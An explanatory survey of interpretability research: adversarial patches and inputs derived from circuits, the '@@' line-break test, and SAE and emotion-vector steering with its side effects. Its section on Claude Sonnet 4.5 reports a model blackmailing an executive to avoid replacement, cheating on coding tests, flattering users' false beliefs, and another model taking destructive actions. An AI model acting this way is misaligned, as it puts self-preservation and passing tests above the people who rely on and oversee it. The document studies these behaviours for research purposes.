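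Carter and colleagues tested dozens of such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the target class about 40% of the time, or about half the time when the best size and corner were used. According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, the noodle patch worked 45% of the time, and some other patches worked up to 93% of the time.

Any patch might change a label just by covering part of the object, so the researchers compared each one with a patch of random noise. This control doesn't test whether someone could have chosen the patch without the map. Noodles are an easy guess for a wok, since woks are often used to cook them. A baseball is a much less obvious way to change a whale's label to shark, so it is better evidence that the map helped. Carter and colleagues say they found these weaknesses through the map, before they knew to look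 for them.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described individual neurons with logical formulas. In ResNet-18, a network that classifies scenes, the formula for one neuron was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A computer search chose the formula that best matched the parts of images where the neuron was strongly active, as measured by

overlap = area where both apply / area where at least one applies

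The average overlap was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas with up to ten concepts. Most of the formulas are therefore loose descriptions, so a prediction based on one could easily fail.

These neurons feed directly into the class scores, so their weights show which classes they support. The neuron for water that isn't blue supports "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas turned the water in a photograph blue, the label changed to "grotto". A neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the label from "corridor" to "clean room". The igloo worked quite reliably at different positions as long as it wasn't too small. Another pasted object, meant to change the label from "street" to "fire escape", was less reliable.

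Mu and Andreas also tried the images on three other networks trained on the same photographs. The blue water misled many of the networks, which the researchers take as a sign of bias in the training data. The igloo misled only ResNet-18. The igloo is better evidence for the value of studying neurons, because someone who knew only the training data could hardly have predicted a weakness specific to one network.

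Mu and Andreas used the same method on a model that reads two sentences and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron responds to "nobody" in the second sentence and supports the answer "contradiction". Given "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", the model correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as implied. When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the first neither implies nor contradicts, the model answered "contradiction". Earlier research had already found that "nobody" is strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, so counting words would have suggested the same attack. All these examples were made by hand and chosen individually, so they give no success rate.

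### Misleading images in bulk

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, automated the design of such images. They worked with versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer, where the effect of a single neuron is hard to see. Its direct contribution to the output is negligible, and ablating it reveals little because other neurons encode the same concept. The researchers therefore calculated what a neuron contributes through the attention heads in later layers, which they call its *second-order effect*:

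effect = Σ (activation at patch × attention to patch) × v

The sum covers all image patches and all later heads, and v is a vector that depends only on the weights of the neuron and the head.

Each neuron had a large second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and the effect pointed mostly in one direction. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so Gandelsman and colleagues could approximate this direction with a weighted sum of the vectors for a few words. The words for one neuron included both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a kind of car. If CLIP uses the same neurons for unrelated things, an image of one of them should raise the score of the other. The researchers turned this into a procedure:

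1. Choose the 100 neurons whose directions best separate two classes, such as "dog" and "deer".
2. Score 30,000 common words by their weight in these neurons, remove synonyms of the wrong class and keep the top 25.
3. Have a language model write image descriptions that combine the right class with some of these words and leave out the wrong class.
4. Generate images from the descriptions, and discard by hand any that show the wrong class or lack the right one.

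They compared this with three baselines. One used random neurons, and another used *indirect effects*, meaning the total change in the output when a neuron's activation is replaced by an average. The "similar words" baseline used no neurons at all. It took the words whose CLIP vectors were closest to the direction that separates the two classes. The table gives the number of images out of 100 that CLIP misclassified when it had to choose between the two classes, averaged over three runs:

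| Right class → wrong class | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

This comparison is better than those in the earlier image studies because it measures what the neurons add. On average, 9.7 in 100 images made using second-order effects misled CLIP, compared with 2.1 in 100 made using similar words. The advantage is clear for dogs and deer but doubtful for birds and frogs, where results varied by several images from run to run.

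The attack still failed on at least 92% of the images for every pair except dogs and deer. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that the language model can write a poor description and that the image generator can leave out important objects. Neurons may also affect one another in ways that the calculation ignores. The low success rate hardly matters to an attacker, who can generate thousands of images and keep the ones that work. But the analysis only identifies objects that make an error more likely, and can't be used to reliably predict which images will cause one.

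### Repeated names in GPT-2

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then end with words like "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". She is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so researchers call the task *indirect object identification* (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, does this. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

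To find the heads responsible, they worked backward from the output. They took a head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it along a single route through the model, for example from that head straight to the logits. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped, that route mattered. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, and its main steps are:

1. *Duplicate-token heads* act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record its position. Some induction heads do the same job by attending to the word after the first "John".
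2. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) act at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up this information and pass it to the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
3. *Name-mover heads* also act at the last word. They attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to. With "John" suppressed, they mostly copy "Mary".

The model lists the names, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. Some other heads in the circuit make the right answer less likely, and others take over if the name-mover heads are removed.

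The S-inhibition heads transmit both the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" was approximately

logit difference = 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to "Mary" instead. T is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it is an unrelated name and −1 if it is "Mary". With both signals reversed, the formula predicts a difference of −3.30, and the measured difference was −3.16. The model therefore preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

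This mechanism has an obvious weakness. If the model finds the answer by removing repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the part where John gives something away. Since any extra sentence might have an effect, they also tested versions where the inserted sentence was about John. An error here means that the model preferred "John":

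| Inserted sentence | Logit difference | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| About John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| About Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence wasn't the problem. The direction of the result is also informative, because someone who knew only that language models tend to repeat recent words might have expected another "Mary" to make "Mary" more likely. But Wang and colleagues concede that, with enough effort, someone could have found these examples without the circuit. Someone who tried a few sentences and noticed that the model avoids repeated names could have made the same prediction.

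The circuit predicted the direction of the change much better than it predicted the size. If the model removed every repeated name, it would have none left and should do no better than chance, but it was still right more than three-quarters of the time. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, with 200 prompts of each type. The logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12 with one extra "Mary" and to 1.23 with two. A difference of 2.12 still makes "Mary" about eight times as likely as "John". If the model suppressed whichever name occurred most often, it should have preferred "John" when "Mary" occurred three times, but it still preferred "Mary".

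Nainani and colleagues traced the partial failure to the S-inhibition heads. One splits its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", while two others still attend mostly to "John". The model also did better when "Mary" was the first name in the text, perhaps because an earlier head mainly attends to whichever name came first. A new search for the circuit on these prompts found the same 26 heads, with extra connections from the repeated "Mary". So Wang and colleagues had identified the right heads, but their three-step summary was too simple to predict how often the model would fail. The original circuit, run by itself, doesn't reproduce the errors either.

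### The marker that disrupts line breaks

The "@@" test in Claude 3.5 Haiku is based on a more detailed mechanism and has a broader set of controls. In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the text is about 50 characters wide and its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. In a version about element 50, a space and "tin" bring the line to only 46 characters, so the word fits.

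The model works out these lengths and compares them in four steps:

1. Heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Each attends to the line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over the tokens nearby. The heads make this switch at different points, so together they indicate how many tokens the line contains. Their output corresponds to about four characters per token, with a correction for longer or shorter ones.
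2. At each line break, a partly different set of heads uses a similar method to count back to the previous one, which gives the width of the line.
3. *Boundary heads* compare the current count with the width, and attend strongly to the earlier line break when the count is slightly lower. Several heads do this at different distances. One head alone would respond in much the same way to 5 remaining characters as to 17.
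4. The model combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word doesn't fit, a line break becomes more likely.

Gurnee and colleagues then looked at what the important counting heads do in other kinds of text. In diffs, which list changes to code, some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to "@@". This marker separates information about the change from the code itself, so a useful count in a diff may start there instead of at the line break. In ordinary prose, however, attending to "@@" should spoil the count.

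In the unaltered aluminum text, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. With "@@" inserted, it no longer predicted the break. Also as expected, the heads now attended to the "@@" as well as to the previous line break.

To check whether any meaningless characters would have had this effect, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same places, half of which repeated one character. Most strings lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and it usually remained the most likely next token. Repeating a character made no clear difference. A few strings had a large effect, and most of these look like code or separators, such as "}}", ">>", "||" and "@@" itself.

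This test supports the prediction, since "@@" was among the few strongest strings. It also shows that "@@" isn't unique, and that someone could have found it by trying strings one after another without looking inside the model.

The strings that disrupted the line break most also tended to disrupt the counting heads' attention most. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the single success with "@@", which could have been luck or due to some other property of the marker. It is still a correlation, though. Code-like strings might also lead the model to predict code, where long lines are common, and that could affect line breaks through a different mechanism. A stricter test would insert "@@" while holding the heads' attention at its normal values. The comparison also used only one text for all 180 strings.

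Gurnee and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two texts. If the part after the "@@" was longer than the other text, the model chose the other text as the shorter one. This fits the idea that the model restarts its count at the marker, which is a more specific explanation than that "@@" confuses it.

Other models count characters too, so the test could be repeated on them. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that a simple linear formula can recover a character's position in the line from the activations of several openly available models. The formula explained 87% of the variance in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and 79% in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, but only 36% in GPT-2. GPT-2 models also predicted only 12 to 20% of line breaks correctly, compared with 78% for Gemma 2. T-Tech did not test "@@".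 If the explanation is right and these models have also learned to count from the marker in diffs, "@@" should disrupt line-break prediction much more in Gemma 2 than in GPT-2, which does little counting.

### Successful inputs and missing failures

When a constructed input works, it supports the claim that the component behind it matters to the output, but the support is weaker if many other inputs would also have worked. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes an automated search for images that cause errors when pasted into other images. The search, which used no human judgment, reproduced attacks from earlier studies and found hundreds of other easily described weaknesses in an ImageNet classifier. If a network has that many weaknesses, a researcher with a mistaken explanation may still find one by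 chance. The random-neuron baseline for CLIP and the 180 strings for Claude give some idea of how often this happens, but there is no comparable figure for the baseball and the igloo.

Failed attempts are even harder to count. Carter and colleagues mention that some pairs of classes yielded no useful patches and that some cells on their map suggested objects that had no effect, but they don't say how many. Gandelsman and colleagues used ten classes, which form 90 ordered pairs, and their table covers five of them. A success rate such as 40% measures how often chosen patches work on new photographs, not how often a suspected weakness turns out to be real.

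## Feature steering: what the label promised and what the model did

An inserted "@@" changes many activations at once. Steering leaves the text alone and changes a single feature. If h is the activation vector at some layer and d is the feature's direction in the SAE's decoder, the simplest version is

new h = h + α · d

where α is the strength. A negative α turns the feature down. Clamping instead fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value c. If the activation was f before and nothing else changes, this gives

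new h = h + (c − f) · d

Where the feature is inactive (f = 0), clamping it to c is the same as adding c · d. Researchers often state the strength as a multiple of the feature's highest observed activation in ordinary text.

A feature's label usually comes from the texts on which the feature is active. Researchers who use the label to choose a feature for steering are predicting, usually without saying so, that turning up a feature that is active on X will make the model produce X and little else. SAE training doesn't guarantee this, because it takes no account of what later layers do with a feature.

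### The demonstrations in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues labeled features in Claude 3 Sonnet by the texts that activated them, then steered the model on prompts where the features were inactive, so the effects of steering were new evidence about the labels. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. The same feature was used to make Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model whose answers kept returning to the bridge. A reader could have correctly predicted the subject from the label, but not that the model would claim to be the bridge instead of just mentioning it. The model also clearly produced more than text about the bridge, since it brought the bridge into answers about unrelated topics.

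A feature for code errors was active on a misspelled variable ("rihgt") in three programming languages and on mistakes such as division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Clamping the feature to three times its maximum made the model respond to correct code with an invented error message. Clamping it to −5 times its maximum made the model respond to faulty code with the output that the correct version would have given. With a slightly different prompt, the model rewrote the code without the bug, though this result depended on the details of the prompt.

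The most exact prediction concerned a feature for functions that add numbers. The researchers gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and turned the feature up. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. Someone who knew only the feature's label could have predicted this particular wrong answer.

A feature for flattery also worked as its label suggested. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the unaltered model politely pointed out that the saying was old. With the feature set to five times its maximum observed activation, the model called the user an unmatched genius.

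These are individual examples, and the researchers chose the features partly because they were easy to interpret. They found most of them by prompting the model on a subject and looking for the most active features. They picked some others by estimating each feature's effect on the output, so steering isn't an independent test of those. Steering strength varied from 2 times the feature's maximum activation in one demonstration to 20 times in another. The paper gives no success rate for a random sample of features.

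Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with one baseline. For a few concepts, they took the positive and negative examples they had used to find a feature and subtracted the average activation on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones. Steering with the resulting vector mostly failed, even where steering with the feature had worked. However, they had only a handful of examples per concept, and they caution that such vectors may do better with more data.

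### Intended and off-target effects

In the same paper, the researchers mentioned the possibility that a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest, and said they had seen no evidence of this. Five months later, a team that included several of them reported some evidence in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). The team tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, again in Claude 3 Sonnet, using multiple-choice tests with many questions instead of reading a few outputs.

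They first tested how steering affected the model's general ability, using MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. They tried nine steering strengths between −20 and 20. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. If the units match those of the earlier paper, the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, at a strength of 10, was well outside the range.

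Within the range, many effects went in the direction expected from the labels. Raising the feature for an anti-abortion stance from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and raising the feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47. A feature for political neutrality moved the share from 32% to 50%, an even split.

Other effects were harder to anticipate. The anti-abortion feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although it didn't appear to be active on text about immigration. An immigration feature raised that share by only 3.9 points. Someone could have guessed the direction of this side effect from knowing that the two opinions often go together in American politics, but not from the texts that activated the feature. The feature labeled "gender bias awareness" increased age bias (by 13%) more than gender bias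 (by 10%), which is harder to explain in a similar way.

That feature's label also named the right subject without indicating whether steering would raise or lower the bias. The measured bias went up, although "awareness" of gender bias might be expected to reduce it. An earlier demonstration had given a sign of this. Durmus's *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (2024) gives the feature's number as 24442848, and Templeton and colleagues had turned up a feature with the same number and asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. The model stopped alternating between "he" and "she" and recommended "she", because nursing has historically been a female profession. They presented this as an effect that matched the label, but a test that counts stereotyped answers would count the same tendency as bias.

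The best result came from features labeled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance". Both tended to lower bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias. At a strength of 5, the second feature reduced age bias by 17% and overall bias by about 3%, with no loss of accuracy on the test. These effects match the labels, but the team noticed the two features while testing 29, so the result needs to be replicated on new features with similar labels.

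Anthropic concludes that there is no inherent reason why the contexts that activate a feature should match its effect on the output. The evidence is limited because the team drew only ten answers per question, which made the scores noisy, and steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered. In a small comparison, changing the prompt instead of steering had similar side effects on the abortion and immigration questions. Some of the side effects may therefore come from how the model associates political opinions rather than from steering itself.

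### Steering against simpler methods

A larger comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), tested a dozen ways of making a model write about a given concept. It used 500 concepts and the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The concepts came from the labels of features in publicly available SAEs for these models, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

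For each concept, the steered model answered ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with it. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which is 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1, and zero if any rating is zero. This suits the prediction behind steering well. The first rating measures whether the model produces X, and the other two fall if it produces X at the expense of everything else. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half, so a badly chosen strength can't explain a low score.

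The simplest alternative was the difference-in-means vector, which is the kind of vector that Templeton and colleagues had tried:

w = average h on texts with the concept − average h on texts without it

This time there were 72 texts of each kind. The table gives the mean scores, averaged over the two layers tested in each model:

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
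| Prompting (asking for the concept) | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Vector trained for detection and steering (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

SAE features did much worse than prompting at steering, and the gap was wider in the larger model, where prompting improved and SAE steering did not. Difference in means had a smaller advantage over SAE features, beating them on about 59% of concepts. ReFT-r1 also adds a multiple of one vector to the activations, and it steers these models fairly well, so the steering formula can't be the main problem. The SAE feature with the matching label usually isn't a direction that steers well.

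How reliably a direction in the model responds to a concept is a poor guide to how well steering with it will produce that concept. Besides using the feature whose label matched the concept, Wu and colleagues tried the feature that best detected it in the training texts. This raised the chance that a text with the concept scored higher than a text without it from about 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score did not improve (0.157, compared with 0.165). A linear probe was even better at detection (0.94) and even worse at steering (0.098).

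With every method that adds a vector, instruction following got worse as the steering got stronger. Other studies found similar drawbacks when they steered models toward safer behavior. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplified features to make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests. The model then also refused more harmless ones and did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a question on those tests, so extra refusals don't explain the lower scores. One could predict the refusals of harmless requests from a label such as "refusal", but not the lower test scores.

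An average can also hide a side effect. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. The forum post *Mind the coherence gap* compares prompting with Auto Steer, Goodfire's feature-steering tool, and calls keeping the text coherent a significant challenge for steering.

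### Wrong features or wrong labels

Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests used badly chosen features. Wu and colleagues accept part of this. They attribute the low scores at least partly to the labels, which came from an automated process that tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 that is active on the word "primary". Turning it up a little did nothing, and turning it up a lot made the model write "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature like this can be perfectly labeled and still fail to produce its concept, because it registers a word that has already appeared. Another feature was not active on words for hair, but turning it up made the model write coherent text about hair. A search based on activating texts would have missed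 this feature.

They therefore score each feature by its effect on the output and discard those with little effect. With this selection, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.546 on AxBench at one layer and 0.470 at the other, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. The selection accounts for only part of the improvement. Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 without discarding any features, probably because they steered somewhat differently, running the altered features through the SAE's decoder and replacing the original activation with the result. The higher scores also seem to cover only the concepts whose features survived the selection, while the scores for other methods cover all 500. Even so, the selection clearly helped. The best SAE score was close to LoRA's 0.602 at the same layer, but only half the score for prompting.

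Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also come close to LoRA on AxBench by using labeled examples to select and name features. They call their work a partial rebuttal. It supports the view that SAE dictionaries contain useful directions for steering, but it offers less support for the original labels, which the method replaces. The method also gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, their ability to find concepts without labeled examples.

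Better labels may not be enough, because the effect of a feature can depend on the text around it. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many different contexts and recorded how the logits changed each time:

change in context c = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

If a feature had one consistent effect, these changes would all point in about the same direction. Few features in three kinds of SAE for the smaller Gemma 2 model behaved this way. Features involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had organized effects, but these usually spanned several directions. Features involved in copying or in following a rule from the prompt had scattered effects. This makes sense, because a feature that helps to copy a word has to raise the logit of whichever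 word the prompt contains. Such a feature may have a clear function, but no list of words can describe what it will make the model write. Hoang and colleagues removed features instead of turning them up, so their results are indirect evidence about steering.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The strongest recent evidence for predictions about steering comes from a much more capable model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it, averaged the activations over these stories, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed directions that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. This method is a more careful version of the difference in means and does not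 use an SAE.

The first experiment tested whether activations predict the effects of steering. The researchers listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between pairs of them. They used these choices to score each activity with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Then they measured how active each emotion vector was when the model read about each activity. The correlation with the Elo scores was 0.71 for the "blissful" vector and −0.74 for the "hostile" vector.

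If these vectors influence the model's choices, adding "blissful" while the model reads about an activity should make it prefer that activity, and adding "hostile" should do the opposite. The researchers steered the model with each of 35 vectors on half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the activities' Elo scores by 212 on average, which on the usual scale turns an even choice into one where the model picks the activity about 77% of the time. "Hostile" lowered them by 303. A vector's correlation with the model's preferences before steering predicted the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85 across the 35 vectors).

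This is a much better test than a few striking outputs because it compares a numerical forecast with the measured result for every vector. However, the researchers chose the 35 vectors to include both strongly positive and strongly negative ones, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The forecast also came from the same 64 activities and the same kind of choice as the test. It relied on more than a label, because the researchers had to measure how each vector related to the behavior.

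They then turned to behavior with higher stakes. In one test, the model acts as a company's email assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced, and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model, because the final one recognized the scenario as a test too often to attempt blackmail. Across six variations of this kind of scenario, with 50 runs of each, the "desperate" vector was more active where blackmail was more common, and "calm" was less active. They tested whether the vectors were a cause by adding or subtracting them at 5% of the typical size of the activations:

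| Steering in the replacement scenario | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" or more "calm" | 0% |

Results were similar on seven programming tasks that had no honest solution. The researchers measured how often the model cheated, for example by writing code that passed the tests without doing what the user asked for. As they raised the "desperate" vector from its lowest to its highest setting, the rate rose from about 5% to about 70%.

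These results fit the labels, but in a different way from the Golden Gate Bridge result. In a programming run with the "desperate" vector turned up, the model cheated, as a desperate person might, while its text contained no clear sign of desperation. Predicting this takes an idea of how desperation affects people as well as the label. Someone who knows how desperate people behave could make the same forecast without seeing any activations. The vectors add evidence that the model's representation of desperation influences its behavior even when the text doesn't reveal it.

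The labels predicted behavior less reliably for other emotions. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering away from "nervous" increased it, apparently because the model then expressed fewer moral doubts. Steering toward "angry" increased blackmail at low strength and reduced it at high strength, but the model did not behave better at high strength. It exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten with. In another test, steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

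A forecast can also fail when the model and the situation change. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the alignment assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a study of reckless actions during tasks. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common because the model deliberated less, while vectors for frustration, paranoia and cautious personas had the opposite effect. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have led one to expect calm to make a model safer in general. Calm may remove a motive for blackmail and also a reason to double-check a risky command, which would plausibly explain both results, but the label alone doesn't indicate which of these matters in a new situation.

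Stronger models have made steering look more powerful, but its effects are still hard to predict from a feature's label. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models, because the emotion studies also used better vectors than the SAE studies did. Larger models may also resist steering more. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (Graziano, 2026) used SAE features to push models off topic while they answered questions. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with words such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Smaller models did this less often. Removing 26 features that seemed to be involved cut the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. In such a model, the effect of steering depends on the steered feature and on whether other parts of the network detect and correct the change.

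## Forecasting a feature's steering effect before applying it

Anthropic's tests on social bias and the AxBench comparison both showed that a feature's label can be a poor guide to what steering with it does. Researchers have since tried to make better forecasts from the feature's weights, the words it promotes or a short trial. Some of these forecasts cover what a steered model will write, while others cover only how strong or consistent the effect will be.

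### Why activation and effect can differ

A label based on activating texts describes what an SAE's encoder detects. Steering adds the feature's decoder direction, so its effect depends on that direction and on how later layers respond to it.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but promotes words about war when amplified. The two topics are related, since business writing often uses phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". But someone who had read only the activating texts would have expected steering to produce more text about business.

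A calculation called the *logit lens* gives a quick estimate of the words a feature promotes. It treats the decoder direction d as if it were the final residual stream and converts it straight into logits:

w = W_U · norm(d)

W_U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and norm is the model's final normalization. The feature should promote the tokens with the highest values in w. The calculation uses only weights, so anyone can do it before steering, but it skips the layers between the SAE and the output.

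### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues take the top 20 tokens from the logit lens and use this list to score each feature in two ways. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on the list. For the *output score*, they run the model once on the words "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly, and find the listed token that now ranks highest:

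output score = (1 − r/V) · p − the same quantity without steering

Here r is the token's rank among the V tokens in the vocabulary, and p is its probability.

In an invented example, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and a feature's best listed token ranks 3,000th without steering, with a probability of 0.00001. If turning the feature up moves that token to first place with a probability of 0.8, the output score is 0.99999 × 0.8 − 0.97 × 0.00001, or about 0.8. If the token only climbs to 500th place with a probability of 0.0002, the score is about 0.0002. In the second case, the feature may still have changed the output a lot by promoting tokens that aren't on its list.

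The "primary" feature that made Gemma 2 write "school school school" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The feature that produced coherent text about hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In random samples from Gemma 2, features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third had the reverse. Even when both scores are high, they can be misleading. One feature that is active on "contact" had an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22, but steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, as though "contact" had just appeared.

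Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score predicts steering by counting how many listed tokens appeared in steered texts of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text with all the features, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only those scoring at least 0.9. A cutoff of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

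Some of this gain didn't require the score, since taking features only from later layers already raised the average to about 0.8. The test also counts the same tokens that the score is based on, so it mainly shows that an effect on one token carries over to the next 20. On AxBench, where another language model rates the text, the results were less regular. At one layer of the larger Gemma 2 model, three loose cutoffs raised the steering score by less than 0.1, and most of the improvement came with the strictest cutoff.

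The output score takes little compute because it needs only one run per feature, but that run is itself a small steering experiment, so the score uses a short intervention to predict the effect of a longer one.

### Descriptions written from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked whether descriptions based on a feature's outputs could better predict the effects of steering. They had a language model write descriptions from three kinds of evidence: the texts that activate the feature most, the tokens the logit lens ranks highest and lowest, and the tokens whose logits changed most when they clamped the feature to a high value on random snippets of text.

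They then steered a model with the described feature and with two random ones. A second language model read the description and picked the set of steered texts that matched it, so guessing would be right a third of the time. These are the results for SAE features in the residual stream of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

| Evidence for the description | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 49.2% |
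| Logit lens | 56.5% |
| Measured changes in logits | 54.9% |

The logit lens, which needs no steering, did at least as well as measuring the changes that steering causes. The test was easy because the alternatives were random features, yet the best description still failed more than 40% of the time. Descriptions from activating texts were better at predicting which new sentences would activate a feature. Combining both kinds of evidence improved on the best single kind by 6 to 10% in both tests.

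The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. In 41 cases they were similar, and in 13 they had no clear relation. In the rest, the output description was either more general or added something that the activating texts didn't reveal, as with "war". They compared only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreements may be more common in the dictionary as a whole.

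Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used features' outputs to predict which inputs would activate them. They sampled 1,850 "dead" features, for which a public database had no activating text, and built prompts from the words each feature promotes. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. The team tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, so some successes may be luck.

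### Forecasting side effects

Even a good description doesn't indicate how cleanly a feature will steer. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to forecast this for 300 features in each of four models, which between them used three kinds of SAE. Duan added each feature's direction to the activation at the last token and measured two things. *Stability* is how consistently the feature changes the logits:

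stability = average over contexts of cos(change in this context, average change)

A value of 1 means the changes always point in the same direction. *Collateral spread* is the number of features in a later layer's SAE that change noticeably.

The forecasts used statistics that Duan could compute without steering. One was *crowding*, or how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles those of its nearest neighbors in the dictionary. Others were how often the feature is active, which features are active with it, and how strongly its direction affects the logits through the logit lens. A regression combined these statistics, and Duan scored it on held-out features. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the forecast ordered the features perfectly and 0 means it did no better than chance.

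| Model | Stability | Collateral spread | Best single statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.554 | 0.556 | Crowding |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.590 | 0.613 | Direct effect on logits |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.396 | 0.381 | Length of the encoder vector |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.447 | 0.631 | Direct effect on logits |

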